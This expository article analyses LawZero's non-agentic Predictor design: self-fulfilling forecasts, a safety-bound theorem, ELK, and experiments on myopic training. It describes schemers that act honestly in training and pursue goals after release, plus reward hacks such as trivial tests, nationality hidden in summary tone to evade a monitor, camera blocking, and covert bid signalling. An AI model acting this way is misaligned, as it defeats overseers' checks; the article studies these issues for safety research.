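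*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) tries to remove the choice by letting the oracle answer with a set of probabilities instead of just one. It proves that a self-consistent set always exists, is never empty, and reduces to the ordinary single probability when the forecast has no effect. One version treats all self-fulfilling values evenly, so in the first bank example its answer would have to cover both 0.3 and 0.95. That answer would accurately reflect how much depends on the depositors, but it would also frighten them, and whoever decides whether to publish it has to consider what they will do next.

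Refusing to answer also has effects. If the system publishes forecasts for every bank in the country except one, depositors at that bank may suspect it is in trouble. Bengio and colleagues include silence among the announcements that the Predictor can evaluate, but in their safety analysis they assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option. They say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

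## Could goals appear anyway?

LawZero's training plan never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. That removes the most obvious reason for a network to learn to steer events, but networks also learn things that nobody rewarded directly. To address this, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The proof is only a few lines long, and the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions.

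### Prediction may require planning

A network that forecasts bank failures selects which facts to use, which calculations to do first and when to stop. Training adjusts how it makes these selections so that its forecasts become more accurate. A network that becomes very good at making them may contain a general procedure that searches for whichever step most improves the final answer. Safety researchers call such a procedure an *inner optimizer*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this possibility in 2019.

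While the network is weak, the only useful steps it can find are calculations. A more capable network might also represent the fact that people read its answers, and that some answers would lead them to give it more computing power or easier questions. Giving those answers would also improve its accuracy, so a procedure that picks steps by how much they help might pick them, even though no training example rewarded doing so. The earlier argument about instrumental subgoals would then apply, with accuracy as the final goal.

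The fixed dataset is a partial defense. Nobody acts on the Predictor's answers during training, so trying to manipulate people can't lower the network's loss. Suppose a partly developed planner sometimes answers 60 percent instead of 17 because it mistakes a training question for one whose answer people will act on. The loss goes up, and the next update weakens whatever produced the error. The planner would persist only if it became skilled without making many such mistakes.

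But an early planner might not try to influence the world during training. At first it can't model the outside world well enough to try, so it just predicts. By the time it can, it may also be able to tell training questions from real ones and answer the training questions honestly. It would start to influence the world only after release, when no further update can correct it. A network that never affected its own training data could then affect the records used to train the next one. The Predictor's lack of memory between questions makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, since the same weights could arrive at the same plan each time.

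No fixed dataset can rule out a network that predicts well in training and then pursues a goal of its own after release. It also can't rule out one that predicts well in training and then prints nonsense, but few people worry about that. The first may be more of a concern because planning helps with prediction and printing nonsense doesn't, so training might build most of what a schemer needs just by improving prediction. How worrying this is depends on whether very accurate prediction needs a procedure that ranks events in the world, or only one that ranks calculations. A chess program that searches through moves ranks events within its game, while a program that chooses which term of a long sum to compute next ranks only calculations. It isn't clear which of them a very strong predictor would resemble.

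### A hypothesis with a schemer in it

The training target could also cause problems. The posterior, P_n, averages over every causal model that fits the data. In one of those models, a hidden strategic actor might be producing the data. It would follow the ordinary laws of the world until people started relying on the Predictor, then depart from them.

This model fits every past record exactly as well as the corresponding model without the actor, so their relative weights depend only on the prior, not on past data. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, and the actor takes 20 extra bits to describe. The model with the actor then has about a millionth of the weight of the other, whether the dataset contains a thousand records or a trillion. It would be more worrying if some description of a world containing such an actor were shorter than any direct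 description of the data, because the model with the actor would then start with the larger weight and keep it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because it has no objective concerning its own answers. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The system should also become more cautious, since a model in which a malicious agent is about to cause harm gives that harm a high probability, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

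That works if the model openly predicts the harm, but it is less reassuring if the model is wrong about what is safe. Suppose a new drug has a 30 percent chance of injuring many people, but the model with the hidden actor puts the chance at 0.1 percent. If that model has most of the weight, P_n rates the drug as safe, and so does a Predictor that matches P_n perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Bengio and colleagues measure safety relative to P_n and treat whether P_n is accurate about real hazards as a separate question. They assume a neutral prior and a dataset that nobody has engineered. They also expect models that could support a difficult harmful plan to occupy only a small part of a broad prior, which is plausible but unproved.

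### What the network represents and what it answers

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. The problem is how to make a network report what it represents internally when people can check only some of its answers.

Suppose a network trained on decades of bank records has an internal pattern of activity that reliably tracks whether a bank is hiding losses. Developers then train it to answer "Is this bank hiding losses?" using cases that auditors have settled. The network could learn to answer from that pattern, or it could learn to predict what auditors would conclude. Both methods give the same answers when the auditors are right, but they differ when a fraud is good enough to fool auditors, which is when people most need the network's help.

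LawZero's design addresses part of this problem by requiring the Explainer to state in ordinary language which hidden variables an answer relies on. An explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't support its conclusion makes the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which the objective J penalizes.

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computing power, he says, it might still answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but it wouldn't be confidently wrong. Since future harms are rarely certain, people can ask whether a harm's posterior probability lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95, which is either true or false, rather than whether the harm will happen.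 A guardrail can then block any action unless the Predictor is confident that the risk is below the limit, so unnecessary "unknown" answers would make the system less useful but not less safe.

The argument holds only with unlimited data and computing power. Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes. He proposes that the system estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions when the estimate is low. This should help with visibly unfamiliar questions. But if the network misreads a whole class of questions, it may misjudge its reliability on them for the same reason.

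When someone asked Bengio after the talk which part of the program was likely to be hard, he said the meanings of the hidden variables might drift from the words that label them. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, so he suggested tests that compare the variables' meanings with those of an ordinary language model. Such a test would catch gross errors but might miss a variable that had come to mean "experts accept the claim", since an ordinary language model also learns its meanings from what people write.

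Bengio and colleagues say they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A network could have internal representations that no statement expresses and that the Explainer never reports. They think the remaining danger is an inner optimizer that gives coherent explanations almost all the time but distorts the small fraction of answers that matter for safety. To do serious harm, it would have to distort many of those answers in a coordinated way, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that does so.

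### The safety bound

The argument starts with a harmful event H that people describe in words, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the *log-odds* of H, compared with staying silent. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so an increase in risk from 1 to 2 percent adds about 0.70. If the guardrail's threshold is 0.5, it withholds the answer. If the Predictor wrongly put the risk after release at 1.1 percent, the increase would be only 0.10, and the guardrail would release the answer.

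One such mistake doesn't necessarily make a Predictor dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers anything. The limit applies to the whole deployment, and P_n supplies the probabilities. The definition doesn't refer to goals, so it covers harmful patterns of error whether they come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary training failures, and nobody has to tell the two apart.

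The next step is to sort all possible Predictors by their training loss J into narrow *loss bands*, so that the Predictors in each band are about equally far from P_n. The bound uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

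The bands are needed because trained networks have far lower loss than nearly all networks with random weights. Without bands, comparing the two groups would mostly show the effect of accuracy. Within a band, trained networks are compared with the extremely rare random ones that predict equally well.

The theorem states that, at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. For the proof, let A be the set of dangerous Predictors, let B stand for a loss band, and let ν_t be the probability distribution over Predictors after *t* steps, so that ν_0 describes the random starting point. Then

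ν_t(A) = Σ_B ν_t(A | B) ν_t(B)

≤ Σ_B C_bad ν_0(A | B) ν_t(B)

≤ C_bad R_shell Σ_B ν_t(B)

= C_bad R_shell.

The first line adds up the danger in each band, weighted by the chance that the Predictor is in that band. The second uses the definition of C_bad and the third uses the definition of R_shell. The last line holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

Here is an example with three bands and invented numbers.

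| Loss band | Dangerous at the start, per million | Multiplied by training | Dangerous after training, per million | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| Medium | 5 | 10 | 50 | 30% |
| Low | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60% |

R_shell is 5 per million and C_bad is 40, so by the theorem, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 200 per million, or 1 in 5,000. The actual chance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 39.4 per million. The bound is higher because it multiplies the worst fraction by the worst factor, even though the two come from different bands. An appendix to the paper gives a tighter version that treats each band separately.

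Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because H would require the Predictor to keep underestimating harm on the questions that matter, in ways that fit together, while staying accurate enough elsewhere to remain in its band. Most slightly inaccurate Predictors wouldn't have this pattern of errors. They expect C_bad to be modest because training never favors a Predictor for the effects its answers would have after release. Training includes questions about the risk of H, but the answers are scored only on how close they are to those of P_n. Training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if something that does influence it, such as the size of the gradients, happened to correlate with danger.

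Bengio used the game of Go to illustrate how rare predictors that skillfully steer events should be. If about 1 move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves, someone who plays at random wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. He uses the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, as a rough score for agency. The share of predictors with a given score should shrink exponentially as the score rises, so he thinks training is very unlikely to pick, by chance, one that steers events this skillfully.

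Go also shows why rarity isn't enough to rule out a behavior. Programs learn to win because training rewards them for winning. But even a program trained only to predict the moves of strong players will easily beat a random player, because accurate predictions of good moves are themselves good moves. Training for prediction therefore increases the share of winning programs by an astronomical factor. LawZero has to show that being a good predictor isn't similarly correlated with underestimating harm. That is easier to believe than the equivalent claim about Go, since underestimating harm is a prediction error and the objective penalizes it. But the theorem assumes this claim about how real networks learn.

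### Ten thousand errors or one

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe psychological harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to wear each person down gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve each step. Suppose this takes 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users, and 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 is

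0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They add that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors with the whole pattern of errors.

The independence assumption accounts for almost the entire result. Suppose instead that 1 percent of the Predictors in the band share one blind spot, such as treating a user's growing isolation from friends as a sign of healthy independence. These Predictors make all 10,000 errors, and the others make none. The error rate for any single judgment is still 1 percent, but so is the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors. The number of errors needed hardly matters by comparison. If 5,000 errors were enough to cause the harm, the fraction under independence would still be around 10^−7,000.

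A neural network's errors normally share causes, because the same weights produce all its answers. If it misinterprets one conversation about isolation, it will probably misinterpret the next one too. Networks also need these shared weights to generalize, so developers can't simply train the sharing away.

The appendix describes the same weakness in geometric terms. For each band B, it limits the dangerous fraction after *t* steps of training to

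exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_BΨ_B].

The last term measures how rare dangerous patterns of error are in a neutral sample from the band, and the other terms offset that rarity. N_H(B) is the number of patterns that could lead to H. K_B^μ measures how much the random starting weights favor such patterns, and K_B(t) measures how much training could single them out through properties it responds to. The starting weights may help, because a network that begins with answers near 50 percent greatly overestimates most harms, and the dangerous errors are underestimates.

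In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a space with *d_B* dimensions, roughly one per question. Suppose there are a million dimensions, 10,000 of them matter for H, and a Predictor is dangerous only if those 10,000 contain at least half of its total squared error. On average they contain 1 percent. By the paper's formula, the chance that they contain at least half is less than 10^−350,000.

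Real objectives don't treat all directions alike. A direction is *flat* if moving along it changes the Predictor's answers but hardly changes its loss. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous Predictors may no longer be rare if harmful errors lie along flat directions, because these can make up much of the volume of a band. For example, suppose the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors in which the 10,000 harm-related dimensions each count 10,000 times less than the others. Those dimensions then typically contain about 99 percent of the squared error, instead of the 1 percent they would contain under equal weights. The geometry then gives no reason to think that dangerous Predictors are rare, though it doesn't imply that most Predictors are dangerous, since the errors would also have to be underestimates on the right questions.

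If training seldom tests a shared blind spot, the blind spot creates a flat direction. LawZero requires the objective to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight. This helps, but the minimum applies to the category as a whole. Suppose safety questions get 5 percent of the weight, the blind spot affects 1 in 10,000 of them, and each error adds 5 units of loss. The average loss rises by only 0.000025, which could easily leave the Predictor in the same band as an honest one. The planner that lies only on questions it recognizes as real would be equally hard to detect from the loss if few training questions resembled the real ones.

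### What is proved and what is assumed

The theorem is correct and, as Bengio and colleagues say, purely algebraic once its main assumption is granted. It requires C_bad to be finite, but the bound is useful only when C_bad is well below 1/R_shell. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million, for example, the theorem shows only that the probability of danger is at most 1. The argument that C_bad is small enough is informal.

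The paper acknowledges that neither factor can be computed in practice. Calculating R_shell would require a sample of random networks that predict as well as trained ones, but choosing weights at random will never produce a good language model. Deciding which networks are dangerous would also require probabilities from P_n, which take too much computation to obtain. Designers can't solve the problem by choosing a stricter safety limit, because a lower A_safe leaves less residual risk in the Predictors that meet it but also classifies more Predictors as dangerous, which may increase R_shell.

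LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This goes further than the theorem, which gives the same bound at every step of training and so doesn't show that a Predictor becomes safer as it becomes more accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues aim for a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own", but the theorem doesn't establish this. It allows a small probability of danger, and a Predictor could pursue a goal unrelated to H without counting as dangerous.

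There appears to be no published critique of the theorem itself. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an online forum, examines an earlier result that Bengio and other collaborators published in 2025. In that result, a guardrail uses many theories of the world and blocks an action if any plausible theory assigns it too high a risk of harm. With high probability, the true risk is no greater than the highest risk assigned by the plausible theories. But the proof works only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior probability. The note argues that checking this condition would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem.

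A similar objection applies to the 2026 theorem. To measure directly how far training concentrates on dangerous Predictors, researchers would need a reliable way to recognize one. If they had that, they could discard the dangerous Predictors and wouldn't need the bound. The theorem's main assumption is therefore about as hard to establish as the safety of the Predictor. The theorem could still be useful, because a good theory of how networks learn might show that C_bad is small without anyone examining individual networks.

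### Safety in the limit

Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can fall back on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor's answers should approach those of P_n. A guardrail that uses the Predictor should then behave like one that uses P_n. In symbols, let a_H(Q) be the increase in the log-odds of H from deploying Predictor Q behind its guardrail, and let Q_t be the Predictor after *t* steps. Then

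lim a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe, as *t* → ∞.

This requires neither C_bad nor R_shell. It also doesn't matter whether the Predictor contains inner optimizers, because a Predictor that gives the same answers as P_n behaves like P_n, whatever computation it uses.

The inequality on the right is another assumption, which the paper calls *guardrail adequacy*. The guardrail checks one release at a time, but many small risks can add up. Suppose each of 1,000 releases raises the log-odds of H by 0.01, which is below the guardrail's threshold, and the increases simply add. The total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk becomes a risk of about 2 percent, even though P_n's estimate for every release was correct. For a deployment of limited length, designers could divide a total budget among the releases. A budget of 1, split equally, would let each of the 1,000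 releases add at most 0.001. But the designers would first have to work out how the risks combine in that deployment.

The limit also doesn't establish how close a real training run gets to it. LawZero's accuracy argument allows large errors to persist on unusual questions, as long as such questions become rare among the ones people ask. A planner that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances could meet that standard for a long time. The main theorem is supposed to cover the period when the Predictor is already capable but still imperfect, so anyone who rejects the theorem has no formal guarantee about a Predictor that developers could release.

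### How to test the assumptions

The paper outlines a way to prove its own assumptions wrong. Researchers would train many networks from independent random starting points and record which loss bands they end up in. Testers would then search those bands for dangerous Predictors, for instance by looking for questions on which a network consistently underestimates harm. If they found many in a band, the claim that R_shell is small would fail. (If they searched only trained networks, the fault might lie with C_bad instead, but the safety case would be in trouble either way.)

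Ordinary sampling can't reach the random networks with very low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states of a system have a given energy, even when those states are extremely rare. Another option is Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training so that the network moves among many weight settings with similar losses.

They also propose a more direct check on C_bad. Researchers would take networks with similar losses and test whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predict which networks behave dangerously on some measurable stand-in for H. If so, training could be concentrating on dangerous networks by accident. Adding noise during training might weaken the effect, though nobody has worked out by how much.

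These tests can refute the assumptions but can't confirm them. If 1,000 independent training runs produce no dangerous Predictor, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of runs would produce one. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs, which isn't feasible for a large model. Even then, the conclusion would hold only if testers could recognize every dangerous Predictor they examined, including one that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

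Small experiments would still be worth doing. Researchers could build a toy world in which they can calculate P_n exactly, train thousands of tiny Predictors, and count how often their errors on safety questions share a cause. This would test whether anything like the independence in the chatbot example holds. It wouldn't settle what happens in a network with billions of weights, but finding that errors often share a cause would be informative, since there is no obvious reason why larger networks should have fewer such errors.

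Other safety measures can be adopted before these results are in. *AI Safety* (September 2026), which takes up LawZero's design, treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. Independent checks are most valuable against shared blind spots, provided the checker was built differently enough not to have them. A second Predictor trained on the same data with the same objective might fail on the same conversations.

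## What have experiments shown about training that ignores later results?

LawZero's safety case depends on the claim that training that gives no credit for later results will rarely produce a system that works toward them. Nobody appears to have tested this on a Predictor of the kind LawZero plans, but researchers have tested similar claims on language models, in small simulated worlds and on one very simple predictor. Training designed to ignore later results mostly worked as intended. When it failed, information about those results had usually re-entered training by another route.

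### Rewarding each step by approval

In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on multi-step hacks, in which an early step looks harmless and raises the reward only later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each action only with its immediate reward, r_0, and an overseer's approval, a_0, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. This means setting the earlier discount factor γ to 0 and maximizing r_0 + a_0. A MONA system can still carry out long plans, but training encourages it to learn only those whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

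The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, with the same supervision for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This earned a high reward, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, a test earned no extra reward for making the next step easier. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests.

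In the second setting, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, the correct decision could always be predicted from the applicant's nationality, but only 70 percent of the time from their cash flow. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

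The MONA model earned about that much. The ordinary model earned more, even though a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality found almost nothing to penalize in either model's summaries. The ordinary model had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary presented these figures as a strength when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little money to spare when she was English and otherwise identical. Swapping only the nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary model's score but not the MONA model's.

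Camera Dropbox, the third setting, is a 4×4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards of 1. Each move reduces the total reward by only 0.01, so the agent earns more by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original paper's released data and adds a new experiment.

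| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The 99.9 percent result depends on approval that few real overseers could give. The researchers calculated that approval from a program that already did the task perfectly and as intended. Heath replaced the program with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behavior and one that predicted hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it rarely did the task. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so the zero in the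 last row is weak evidence of safety.

These experiments support part of LawZero's reasoning. The coding and loan models were pretrained on human text and presumably could represent the hacks, and the coding models did try some under both methods. Removing the credit for later rewards was enough to stop training from reinforcing the hacks. But each language-model episode had only two steps, and all the systems were choosing actions for a reward. LawZero's Predictor would start from random weights and would not be trained for an overseer's approval, so we can't infer from MONA results whether learning to predict well produces planning as a side effect.

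### When the overseer looks at results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried giving the overseer better information. In the loan setting, they had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as the approval for that summary. The model in training still got no credit for its own later decisions, but the hacking returned, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account.

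Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer approve plans that seem good to them, without considering what happens when somebody carries the plans out. Relying on a forecast, even an accurate one, can cause the same problem. If the overseer consults a prediction market, traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it works.

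This supports the part of LawZero's plan that bans rewarding predicted consequences as well as real ones. Even if a developer tested a half-trained Predictor on only simulated depositors and kept the version that did best, training could favor forecasts that influence those depositors, judging by the loan experiment. Real depositors might react in the same way.

### A selection loop that undid short-sighted training

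Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found another way that later results can still influence training that is meant to ignore them. They studied systems that change the data they will face later, such as a news recommender that makes its readers easier to predict. Their simplest test is the closest of all these experiments to LawZero's problem, because the learner only makes predictions.

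In each round, the learner guesses two random numbers and is scored on squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses 0 for both has an average error of 2 per round. If it instead always guesses slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, its average error falls to about 1.25, all of it from the second number, so the deliberately wrong guess gives a better score over many rounds.

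Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to guess high to make later rounds easier, because it adjusts each guess only to reduce the error on that guess. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Gradient descent still adjusted each guess only to reduce its own error, and the measure of error hadn't changed. But learners that happened to guess high faced easier rounds, so the selection step copied them. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made the problem worse.

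The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and lowers the reward in the next round by 1, so an agent that ignores later rewards should always defect. Cooperation is a warning sign here because it shows that training has responded to later rewards. Simple short-sighted agents defected, but many short-sighted agents that went through population-based training learned to cooperate.

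Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every round. Selecting after several rounds could capture benefits that the agents ignored, but that can't be the only explanation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table when the selection step compares agents. A different outer loop, which adjusted agents to raise their total reward over a set number of rounds, produced cooperation only when it counted more than one round.

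A similar correlation also caused problems in training without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore all later rewards. Its current move usually matched its last one, so its experience consisted mostly of defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates didn't take the previous move into account, so cooperation looked about as good as defection.

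Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from any reward it gives up. This greatly reduced the problem in both tests, although with ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training produced more accurate recommenders but also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, so a test on weaker systems would have missed it.

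LawZero forbids choosing checkpoints by their results after release, which rules out this kind of selection. Its fixed dataset also keeps a Predictor's answers out of its own training, though they can still enter its successors' training. The Q-learning result shows that a learner can go wrong by learning from its own past behavior even when nobody selects for results. It is hard to say how much this matters for a system trained from scratch every year or two, mostly on data from other sources, because Krueger and colleagues' learners went through many rounds of feedback in tiny worlds where their own choices determined much of what happened next.

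### What short-sighted training costs

A MONA system will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have disapproved of the move, so MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

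How well a MONA system performs depends on the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, an ideal MONA system does at least as well as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with no approval had to look further ahead to complete the task. Adding noise to the approval also made short-sighted agents less reliable, though even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a planning horizon that gave good results without hacking.

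The method does not prevent some hacks. In the coding setting, a model could write code in a single step that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. A MONA system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. And it might take the first step of a longer hack because that step happens to earn approval, then discover how to finish the hack. Because this could happen, the researchers can't prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacking. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which seems right. Before the incidents of 2026, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and fix.

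LawZero's Predictor would probably have different drawbacks. It could give move 37 a high probability of winning if the evidence supported that, even if no human player agreed. It would also have no approval to gain by flattery. But it would not learn from the results of its own answers during training, and it would lose whatever performance today's models get from pretraining on ordinary text and from reinforcement learning. MONA's experiments don't measure either loss.

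### Does learning to act make a model worse at predicting?

LawZero wants a system that predicts very well without acting, so it matters whether skill at predicting can be separated from skill at acting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models that had learned only to predict text with chat assistants made from them by training on human preferences.

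The assistants were consistently worse at predicting the next word in existing documents, including encyclopedia articles, news stories, and the kind of chat data that developers use to train assistants. Additional training on each type of text didn't close the gap, so the loss probably wasn't just a matter of style that a little more training could reverse.

The assistants were very good at predicting their own writing. On its own text, an assistant gave its top choice for the next word an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for an original model. The researchers also had each assistant answer 80 prompts 100 times each. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 of the 100 answers. For example, when asked how Python differs from JavaScript, an assistant repeated several long phrases in the same order in nearly every answer and varied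 the text between them.

Li and colleagues suggest that these phrases work like an outline. They argue that a system that acts over many steps has to make its own future behavior predictable, while a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in the world. A model of limited size would then have to trade one ability for the other. But the repetition could also come from training that rewarded a narrow range of answers, with no planning involved. The researchers could predict more about an assistant's upcoming words from its internal activity than they could for an original model, but we would expect that from repetitive text even without planning.

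More recent work suggests that the damage depends on what reinforcement learning rewards. *Predicting vs. Acting* studied models rewarded for approved answers, whereas *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to commands. The training raised the model's prediction accuracy on one set of tasks from 69.9 to 78.3 percent and also made it better at carrying out tasks. In one case, it had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages. It correctly predicted that changing the routing settings wouldn't help, because the server checked the list of recipients first, so it changed the list instead. Before the training, it had mispredicted the effect of changing the routing settings.

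This is encouraging for LawZero because it suggests that better prediction can make a system more useful for action, as the plan to build agents on top of the Predictor requires. It is also worrying because it suggests that a Predictor would be a valuable component for anybody who wanted to build a dangerous agent. Neither study tests whether a network trained only to predict would start pursuing goals. Li and colleagues found that training a model to act made it worse at predicting, but this doesn't imply that training a model to predict keeps it from acting.

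### Measuring goals before and after reinforcement learning

In his September post, Bengio hypothesizes that reinforcement learning makes models pursue goals. A direct test would measure the same model's goal-directedness before and after reinforcement learning, with everything else unchanged. *Predicting vs. Acting* comes fairly close to this design, but it measures prediction and repetition rather than goal-directedness. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers usually train assistants on example conversations before that.

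In the loan setting of the MONA experiments, the researchers gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen model and measured how much the reward fell when the frozen model made the decisions. Early in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward fell only a little, so the hack required little coordination between writing the summary and making the decision. Later it fell by about half, so the two steps had come to depend on each other, as they would in a plan.

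But the MONA model showed a loss of similar size without hacking. It had learned to write neutral summaries and make good decisions from them, which the frozen model couldn't do as well. So this measure detects dependence between steps, which can be harmless. The nationality swap is more informative because it tests for a specific hidden influence, but researchers can run such a test only if they already suspect what the model is doing.

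Another experiment started with a Camera Dropbox agent that always hacked. MONA training removed the hacking and taught the intended behavior in about as many steps as training a new agent took. This is good evidence that removing an incentive can remove existing behavior, at least in a small network. Removing the incentive may not work as well for goals that a language model has picked up from human writing, since training can only weaken behavior that shows up during training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an established "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

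In one run of the loan experiments, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality openly. It still conveyed nationality covertly, through its tone. The researchers think the model already tended strongly to avoid the subject before reinforcement learning, so it rarely tried mentioning it openly. This supports LawZero's decision to start from random weights, but it makes results from pretrained models a poor guide to how a Predictor would behave.

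A test can also find nothing because training was too weak. In his post, Bengio predicts that agents with overlapping goals will cooperate. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid in a series of auctions, where they could have taken turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents tried several ways to coordinate, including opening bids that secretly signaled how much each could pay, but then went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to problems with the learning setup and treat the result as inconclusive. If they had tested only MONA, they might have credited it with preventing collusion that ordinary training didn't produce either.

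Frozen language models are also hard to test for goals. One test, suggested by Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, is to change what an action does and check whether the system switches to a different action. But a model that only predicts human text would often switch too, because the people it is predicting would. The test would need questions where an honest prediction differs from a strategic answer, as in the example of the two forecasters and the bank.

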